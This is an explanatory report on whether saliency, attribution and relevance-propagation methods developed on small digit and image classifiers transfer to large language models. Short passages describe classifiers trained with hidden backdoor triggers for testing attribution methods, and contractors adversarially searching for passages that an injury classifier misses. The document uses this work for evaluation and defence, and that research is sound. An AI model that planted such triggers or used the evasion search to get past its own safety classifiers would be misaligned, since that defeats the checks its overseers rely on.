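# Which interpretability and verification results from small vision models transferred to large language models

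## From digit classifiers to language models: what changed and what counts as transfer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Verification research tries to prove that those outputs stay within stated limits. Researchers in both fields developed many of their methods on networks that classify images, often very small ones that sort pictures of handwritten digits. They now want to apply these methods to large language models, which produce text and can have millions of times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They have to check method by method whether a finding from the small networks holds for the large ones. This question also matters for current work, because safety researchers still run many experiments on small models. Some of these are model organisms, which researchers train to show an unwanted trait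 so that they can study it.

### The digit classifier

MNIST is a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from a larger American collection. According to Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* (2019), 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote that collection's training digits, and 500 high school students wrote its much harder test digits. By 1994 Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had mixed the two groups so that training and test images would resemble each other. They also scaled every digit to the same size and centred it. With only one object per image and a plain background, the problem is unusually tidy.

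A typical classifier for these images starts by laying the pixels out as a list of 784 numbers, $x$. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), to every entry. With two hidden layers the whole network is

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2),\quad z=W_3h_2+b_3.$$

The list $z$ holds ten scores, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. The entries of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of the hidden neurons. ReLU makes the network piecewise linear, which means that the network acts as a single matrix multiplication plus a constant as long as the same neurons stay above zero.

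These networks range from tens of thousands to a few million parameters. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the report of a contest between programs that prove properties of networks, lists MNIST classifiers with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLU neurons. A classifier with two hidden layers of that width has 269,322 weights and biases. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) studies networks with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons, the smallest of which has 42,310 parameters. A six-layer network in *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) is near the top of the range, with 2,840,586 parameters. It classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

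The main attraction of MNIST was speed. In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) compared it to the fruit fly of genetics because a strong classifier needs a few dozen lines of code and trains in less than a minute, so a researcher can try an idea many times in a day. Dropout, the Adam optimizer and generative adversarial networks all began as MNIST experiments. The images are also labeled, and humans recognize essentially every digit, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Anyone can therefore look at a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to an answer, and form an opinion about it.

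This tidiness also makes MNIST a weak test of explanation methods. Greydanus reports that logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, classifies 94% of MNIST correctly, while networks with hidden layers get over 99%. The problem is so close to linear that a method can succeed on it without explaining very much. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, says that MNIST was the point of reference for over a decade and now serves more as a sanity check.

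Yadav and Bottou tested transfer over a very small step, from MNIST to more MNIST images. The dataset's creators had prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, so Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. A standard convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, had an error rate of 0.82% on the original test images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones. The ranking of different classifiers stayed broadly the same.

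Many early papers also trained larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. These networks had millions or tens of millions of parameters. AlexNet, the best known of them, had about 60 million and was considered large in 2012, but this report calls such networks small by today's standards.

### The transformer language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication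 channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, and for the token at position $i$ each head compares a "query" vector, computed from that token's stream $x_i$, with a "key" vector computed from the stream $x_j$ at every position up to $i$. Softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights:

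$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_OW_Vx_j.$$

The $W$ matrices are fixed after training, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In "Ada went home because she was tired", an attention head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Ada" and copy information from there.

The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, processes each token separately. Much like part of a digit classifier, it applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function, then another matrix. Recent language models mostly replace the digit classifier's ReLU, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth function. A common choice, SwiGLU, computes two linear functions of the input, passes one through a smooth curve, and multiplies the result by the other.

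After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. With $w_k$ for the $k$-th of $n$ tokens, that is

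$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}).$$

They also point out that every block adds to the same stream, so the final scores are a sum of direct contributions from each attention head, each MLP block, and the original embedding. This breakdown is useful for explaining a prediction.

The newest models depart from this textbook picture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model family, describes a residual stream four times the usual width. Learned matrices remix its four parts at every layer, so a layer no longer simply adds its output to what was there before. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model as of July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers use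 linear attention, a variant that uses less computation and carries forward a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. K3's layers can also draw directly on the residual streams of earlier layers. A result on the textbook transformer therefore has to transfer again before it applies to models like these.

### What differs between the two

Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer transformers as others had done with the image classifier InceptionV1, but concluded that the transformer architecture required a rather different approach. Several differences between the two kinds of model explain this, and some of them cause much more difficulty for one family of methods than for another.

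Pixel values are continuous, while tokens are discrete. A pixel can become one percent brighter, and the result is still a picture of the same digit. Verifiers tested on the VNN-COMP networks had to determine whether the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by at most 0.03. A word such as "tired" can't be changed by one percent. A researcher can slightly change its embedding vector, but the new vector generally corresponds to no token, so no user could type it. This is a problem for methods that make small changes to the input or trace a smooth path from a blank input to the real one. Ferrando and colleagues cite several adaptations of such methods to text.

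A less obvious difference is that transformers multiply activations by each other, while a ReLU classifier multiplies them only by fixed weights. In attention, queries multiply keys, and the resulting attention weights multiply value vectors that also depend on the input. SwiGLU adds more products inside the MLP blocks. These products make it harder to attribute an output to individual neurons. If two neurons contribute 3 and 4 to a sum of 7, each one's share is clear. If the network instead multiplies them to get 12, removing either one leaves zero, and no way of dividing the 12 between them is obviously right. Together with softmax and smooth activation functions, these products also mean that a standard transformer is not piecewise linear, so a method built on linear pieces needs an approximation or a new idea.

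Then there is normalization. Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream to keep its numbers in a steady range. Layer normalization does it by

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way the divisor depends on the whole vector. If one layer writes something very large into the stream, the division shrinks what all the other layers wrote, and the tidy sum of contributions is no longer quite a sum. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the operation linear again, and Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their main account altogether. Batch normalization,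 common in image networks, causes no such trouble, since its constants are fixed after training and fold into the neighbouring weights.

The most obvious difference is size. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about six million times as many as the two-layer digit classifier. It uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, but that is still about 180,000 times as many as the classifier has. Its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens, and it accepts a million tokens of input at once. Each run is expensive at this scale, and findings are also harder to check by repeating the training. A researcher who suspects that an MNIST finding is an accident of one training run can train a hundred more networks from different random starts to check, but nobody can do that with a trillion-parameter model.

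Even a very small language model has a large vocabulary. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) trains models in the style of Qwen3, with a vocabulary of 151,670 tokens. The smallest has three layers and 34 million parameters, 29 million of which only turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores.

A language model's output is also open-ended. A digit classifier gives one of ten answers, only one of which is correct. A language model with the vocabulary just mentioned can give more than $10^{51}$ different ten-token replies, and for a request such as "write a short letter of apology" a great many are acceptable. This makes the output harder to explain as well as harder to grade. When a classifier outputs "7", the number to explain is the score for 7. When a language model writes a letter, a researcher might explain the score of the first token, the probability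 of the entire letter, or a property such as honesty, which someone else has to judge. These choices can lead to different explanations of the same letter.

### How the subject of interpretability moved

Over the same years, researchers changed the questions they asked. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that "interpretation" once mostly meant attributing a model's output to parts of its input, as saliency maps do for classifiers, and now more often means studying what large pretrained models represent and compute internally. They regard the two kinds of work as complementary. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, associate the older work with explaining why a model made a particular decision, and the newer work with explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. Bereska and Gavves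 (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, liken the change to psychology's move from observing behaviour to studying the processes behind it. The change makes it harder to record what transferred, because a method can vanish from the literature either because it failed on language models or because people lost interest in the question it answered, and only the first is evidence about transfer.

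### Three questions of transfer

A result from a small vision model can hold for a large language model in a weak or a strong sense, depending on whether the method runs, whether its outputs pass tests of faithfulness (meaning that they match what the network computes), and whether the original conclusion or guarantee still holds. An invented example for each question shows how the answers can differ.

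Whether a method can run on a language model depends partly on how much computation it needs. A method might explain an answer by blanking out every pair of inputs and recording how the answer changes. A digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, which a small classifier can process easily. A prompt of a million tokens has about 500 billion pairs, and each one needs its own pass through the model. The method also doesn't define what it means to blank out a token. A blank pixel is black, but a blank token might be a deletion, a space or a random word, and each choice produces a different text. Choosing one alters the method, perhaps for good reasons, and the results are then partly due to that change.

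An interpretability method can run without errors and still be unfaithful, meaning that its explanation doesn't match the model's computation. Suppose a language model labels the review "The plot was dull" as negative, and an attribution method highlights "dull". A researcher changes the review to "The plot was set in Norway", and the label is still negative. The prompt began with five negative example reviews, and when the researcher replaces them with positive ones, the label flips. The highlight had little to do with the model's computation, and it seemed right because a person would have looked at the same word. An edit can also change the output just by producing text unlike anything in the training data, so a careful test compares several kinds of edit.

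The last case involves a certificate, a proof that the output cannot change in a stated way for any input in a stated set. Suppose someone uses verification software to prove that a digit classifier gives the same answer when each pixel's brightness shifts by up to one percent. This certificate covers a huge number of slightly different pictures, including many that differ only by faint camera noise. They then use the same software to prove that a language model's next token stays the same when each number in the input embeddings shifts by up to 0.01. The proof is correct, but if no two tokens in this model have embeddings that close together, the only text it covers is the original prompt.

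## Saliency maps: gradients from pixels to tokens

The cheapest way to decide which pixels a saliency map should highlight is to use the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for one class, such as "7", the gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Training software already computes gradients with respect to the weights, so a gradient with respect to the pixels needs only one extra pass backward through the network. Nothing in the recipe requires a picture, and researchers have run gradient maps and most of their variants on language models. It is much harder to find out whether the maps are right, and this was already hard on MNIST.

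### Four changes to the plain gradient

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but people usually want to know the effect of a large one. The standard example is a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the map gives the only input a score of zero, even though moving that input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This violates a requirement called sensitivity, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) states in two parts. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score, and a feature that never affects the output must get zero. A digit classifier's output can flatten out in the same way once an image contains plenty of evidence for a 7.

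One variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x\odot\partial S/\partial x$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this doesn't help here, because 2 times 0 is still 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients instead. This method averages the gradient over the points $x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\bar x+\alpha x$, which lie on the straight line from a baseline $\bar x$, usually an all-black image, to the actual input:

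$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. However, the scores depend heavily on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero because of the factor $x-\bar x$. With a black baseline, the dark gaps on the left side that distinguish a 3 from an 8 score zero, however much the network relies on them.

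Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the maps of $N$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $g_i$:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

With $\sigma=1$ in the example, the noise pushes about 16% of the copies below $x=1$, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16.

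Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Suppose a ReLU had input $a$ and the gradient arriving from the layer above is $g$. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ further down if $a$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires $g$ to be positive:

$$g_{\text{down}}=\mathbf 1[a>0]\;\mathbf 1[g>0]\;g.$$

The resulting pictures have crisp outlines and look much more convincing. But in the example, the score is now 0 at every $x$, because the ReLU has a minus sign in front of it and the rule discards negative gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give a two-input network in which one input always gets a score of 0 for this reason, although the output depends on it.

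### Randomizing the network

Researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depend on the trained network at all. In one test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomized only one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others.

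In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The shuffled-label network does no better than chance on new images and can't have learned what a 7 looks like, so its maps should differ from the normal network's. The researchers ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the weight test on networks trained on those two datasets and on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

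Guided backpropagation failed both tests. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, on every architecture and dataset, and for the network trained on shuffled labels it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, also failed. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which is the coarse heat map alone, passed both tests. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

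The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In the map of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when the researchers ignored signs, but with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but whether each one counted for or against the class had become arbitrary. The same pixels stood out because both methods multiply by the input. An MNIST background, for example, is zero, so multiplying the image by almost anything, including random numbers, produces a picture of the digit.

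Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no network or training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The crisp outlines that people had trusted in those maps arguably showed the edges in the photograph rather than how the network made its decision.

MNIST may have made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit can be correct for a trained network even if a random network produces the same map. They designed tasks for which they knew the right map in advance. For one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify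 the digit, both to 99% accuracy. For another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object each time, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is weak, not that guided backpropagation is good, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass once the task is less tidy. That seems right, but the original finding still matters to anyone who uses guided backpropagation on ordinary images, since they can't tell from the saliency map whether the network has learned anything. The dispute has little bearing on language models. Guided backpropagation is defined for ReLUs, so it can't be applied as defined to a model with SwiGLU blocks, which has none.

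### Removing pixels, and what no method can do

A more direct test removes the highlighted pixels and checks whether the network gets worse. But a network may fail on a picture full of grey patches only because it never saw one in training. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels in every training and test image with an average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If a method finds the pixels that matter, the new network's accuracy should drop steeply.

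On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than removing pixels at random. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly did better, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance. The photographs were also highly redundant. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified more than 60% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images.

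Retraining has its own flaw, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the stroke of a 7, it leaves a 7-shaped patch of average grey, which a new network can easily learn to recognize. The method then scores poorly because it selected the pixels precisely. Retraining also doesn't transfer to large language models in practice, since every method and every removal level would need its own pretraining run.

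Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some attribution methods, no way of using the attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, a user might want to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output. The result covers methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, which means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory. The theorems also assume that the possible models include sufficiently flexible functions, as neural networks do.

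An example with a single input shows why. The function $f$ from before, the straight line $g(x)=x/2$, and $h(x)=2x-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which rises to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls, are all 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$. Completeness therefore requires the input's score to be 1 for all three. Yet at $x=2$ a small increase in $x$ leaves $f$ unchanged, raises $g$ and lowers $h$.

This is a worst-case result, so a user who already knows that a model is close to linear can learn more from the same scores. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient because it isn't complete, and it can be used to answer the question for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the features being pixels, so the warning applies equally to integrated gradients on token embeddings.

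### How a token gets a score

A pixel is a single number, but a token's embedding $e_i$ is a vector. A researcher first picks an output to explain, usually the score $\ell_y$ of one generated token $y$. The gradient with respect to $e_i$ is then a vector too, and the researcher has to collapse it into one score. Two common ways are its length and its product with the embedding:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i=e_i\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial e_i}.$$

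The gradient's length and its dot product with the embedding can differ badly as measures of a token's influence. For an embedding of $(2,-1)$ and a gradient of $(1,3)$, the length is about 3.2, which suggests that the token is influential, but the dot product is $-1$, which suggests that it slightly lowers the output. Integrated gradients uses the dot product, but replaces $e_i$ with $e_i-\bar e$ and averages the gradient along the path from $\bar e$ to $e_i$.

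It also needs a baseline, which again raises the question of what counts as a blank token. Researchers have used a zero vector, the padding token and the end-of-sequence token, but an ordinary language model hasn't learned to treat any of them as an absence of information.

Methods that delete tokens have the same problem. Deleting "plot" from the review "The plot was not dull" leaves "The was not dull", which hardly occurs in any training text, so the output may change because the text is ungrammatical. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the output may change because the model is responding to a different claim. Neither change cleanly measures how much the missing word contributed.

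Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over every token that could stand in the gap. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_t P(r\mid p\text{ with }t\text{ at }\mu)\;P(t\text{ at }\mu\mid\text{rest of }p)}.$$

A language model only predicts forward, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the last factor from its next-token probabilities. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the response "Paris", "France" scores high because other countries could plausibly replace it but would make "Paris" unlikely. Hardly anything except "of" fits after "capital", so "of" scores close to zero. This keeps the comparison among plausible texts, but it also gives any highly predictable token a low score, even if removing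 that token would severely disrupt the model's prediction. Computing a single score in full requires a sum over the entire vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on a small sample of eight models and seven prompts.

### Do the scores beat random numbers?

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models. They started from a test that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. If the output stays close to the original, the scores have good sufficiency. The test also measures comprehensiveness, which is good if the output changes a lot when the test instead tends to remove high-scoring tokens.

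The test had a serious bias, because a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores came out ahead on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all the scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

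$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

They then varied $\pi$ from 5% to 95% and measured the area under the resulting curve. The table below shows averages over five datasets of classification and free writing for the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (higher is better in both columns).

| Source of the scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.510 | 0.377 |
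| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 0.593 | 0.420 |

All the methods beat random numbers on sufficiency, so the scores contain information about the model. On comprehensiveness, integrated gradients and gradient times input were slightly worse than random. Redundancy may be part of the reason, as with the photographs, since a review that calls a film dull often does so more than once. Integrated gradients has a theoretical advantage over the plain gradient because it fixes the one-ReLU example, but it did slightly worse in both columns of the table and took about ten times as long on the 8-billion-parameter model (6.45 seconds per review instead of 0.63). The attention weights, which the model computes anyway, beat all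 three methods inherited from vision.

On short film-review sentences with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, most methods had an advantage in sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the words, a weakness not visible in the averages. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the task requires that much context or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings is still unlike anything a person would write. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, does best on comprehensiveness but fairly poorly on the test that inserts whole words in order of importance.

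A language model's answer also depends on text the model has already generated, a complication digit classifiers don't have. Suppose a prompt reads "Ann has 3 bags of 4 apples. She eats 2." The model first writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". An attribution of the last step to the prompt alone will probably highlight "She eats 2" and miss "3 bags of 4 apples", because that information reaches the answer through the 12 the model wrote.

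Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect routes. They run any existing attribution method on every generated sentence, including its dependence on earlier generated sentences. They then set negative scores to zero and rescale each sentence's scores to add up to one. If the final step in the example gets 0.3 from "She eats 2" and 0.7 from the first step, and the first step gets 0.9 from the sentence about bags, then that sentence receives $0.7\times0.9=0.63$ of the credit for the answer. With all the rescaled scores in a matrix $A$, the sum over every possible route is

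$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In arithmetic problems that included irrelevant sentences, they counted how many of the needed sentences received roughly their fair share of the credit. The graph method improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. They also deleted the prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original answer's probability fell. The graph method did better in all 80 comparisons in their two main tables, with average improvements of 11% and 16%.

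The consistency is impressive, but coverage is still low. The best in any combination was 0.635, and integrated gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached only 0.151 with the graph and 0.160 without it. In the deletion test, where lower is better, integrated gradients with the graph scored 0.412 on the same model and problems, against 0.221 for removing one sentence at a time. That comparison favours the second method, since the test removes sentences too. Still, the graph can't correct poor attribution scores. It also assumes that influence multiplies along a route and is never negative, which is a poor fit for a sentence whose whole role is to rule something out.

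### Training the model for its explanations

Julius Adebayo, the first author of the sanity checks, now works on a more radical solution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last author, argues that attribution fails on ordinary language models because training rewards good predictions without defining how a model should respond when a token is missing. Any method that later estimates what the model would do without a token is therefore measuring its behaviour on unfamiliar input.

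They call an attribution faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of change. A gradient can fail the first condition because a local slope needn't match the effect of removing a word. Actually deleting the word fails the second, because training hasn't prepared the model for inputs with words missing.

Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct tokens that had been randomly replaced with a special mask token. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use its embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap also includes the effect of a second interpretability feature, a layer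 that routes predictions through named concepts.

Steerling-8B removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, but whether its token scores are faithful remains an open question, because the paper's four interpretability measures concern the concept layer and don't test the token scores against random ones. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask to a word as a series of states the model was trained on, but it was trained only on whole words and whole masks, which are the two ends of the path, and never on the blends in between. Swapping a token for the mask outright would stay within the training conditions but take one extra run per token. Either way, the approach requires building a new model, and it can't explain the next-token predictors that most people use now.

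### The critics, and a use that worked

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott list saliency maps among the interpretability projects that caused excitement and then disappointed. They cite the finding that the maps barely changed when researchers randomized a network's layers. This is true of guided backpropagation, but they present it as a result about saliency maps in general. Plain gradient maps did change when the layers were randomized, so they passed the test.

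Stronger evidence comes from Casper and colleagues (2023), who trained image classifiers to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, and tested whether 16 attribution methods could locate it. Most of the methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map, measured by average distance from the correct answer. The exception was occlusion, a simple method from 2013 that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. A blank map is harder to beat than it sounds, because a map can point a person to the trigger without covering it exactly and still score badly. Even so, a map with a single bright pixel on the trigger and nothing elsewhere would have beaten it.

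Even faithful maps would arguably be of limited use, because each describes only one input that somebody already has. A map doesn't show which other inputs would make the model misbehave, and a person could often learn as much by running the model on varied examples and looking for patterns in the results.

The best evidence that saliency can be useful comes from a language model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to find passages that described an injury but that a classifier passed as harmless. For some of this work, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the tokens with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. They needed 13 minutes per failure with the tool and 20 without it. After the researchers retrained the classifier on failures found this way, the times rose to 26 minutes with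 the tool and 44 without it.

The tool combined highlights with suggestions, so its success can't be attributed to saliency alone. Finding each failure still took a person's time, and the search stayed close to existing passages. The contractors used the highlights as hints about where to edit, and the classifier then scored the edited passage. A misleading highlight wasted only one attempt, so the highlights didn't have to be faithful to be useful.

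## Relevance propagation: from image heatmaps to circuits inside language models

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began as one of several methods for drawing heatmaps of images. It works backward through a network one layer at a time, scoring every neuron along the way before it scores the pixels. In image classifiers, the neuron scores were mostly a step toward the heatmap. In language models, they have become more useful than the scores for the input words, because researchers can check a claim about a neuron more cleanly than a claim about a word.

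### Sharing out the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the network's score for one class, such as "7", and divides that score among the neurons below. Suppose neuron $k$ has already received relevance $R_k$. Each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $a_iw_{ik}$ to its input, where $a_i$ is the lower neuron's activation and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between the two. LRP splits $R_k$ in proportion to these contributions, and each lower neuron adds up what it receives from all the neurons above:

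$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}\,R_k.$$

For each $k$ the fractions add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation, and it means that the pixel scores add up to the class score.

For example, take a network with two pixels, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-x_2)=2,\qquad \text{output}=3h_1+h_2=11.$$

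The hidden neurons contributed 9 and 2 to the output, so those are their relevances. The pixels contributed 1 and 2 to $h_1$, so its relevance of 9 splits into 3 and 6. They contributed 4 and −2 to $h_2$, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. The first pixel gets 3 + 4 = 7 and the second gets 6 − 2 = 4, which add up to 11, the same total as for the hidden neurons. The −2 means that the second pixel lowered $h_2$.

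Conservation alone doesn't make scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues point out that one could divide a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores would still add up correctly, but every pixel would get the same sign, so none could count against the class. Under the proportional rule, if the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so implementations usually add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator.

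Bach and colleagues demonstrated LRP on MNIST, synthetic images of geometric shapes, PASCAL VOC 2009 photographs and a pretrained ImageNet network. On a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same pixel scores as gradient times input. In the example, multiplying the gradient (7, 2) by the pixel values (1, 2) gives scores of 7 and 4. A black MNIST pixel therefore scores zero under this rule too, regardless of how it affects the network's output. LRP differs from gradient times input only when researchers change the rule for particular kinds of layer, as they had to do for transformers.

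### Why the rules failed on transformers

Researchers applied LRP to text before transformers complicated its use. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to convolutional text classifiers, assigning relevance to words instead of pixels. Those networks have much the same layers as image classifiers, but transformers contain three operations that the proportional rule can't handle: products of activations, normalization and softmax.

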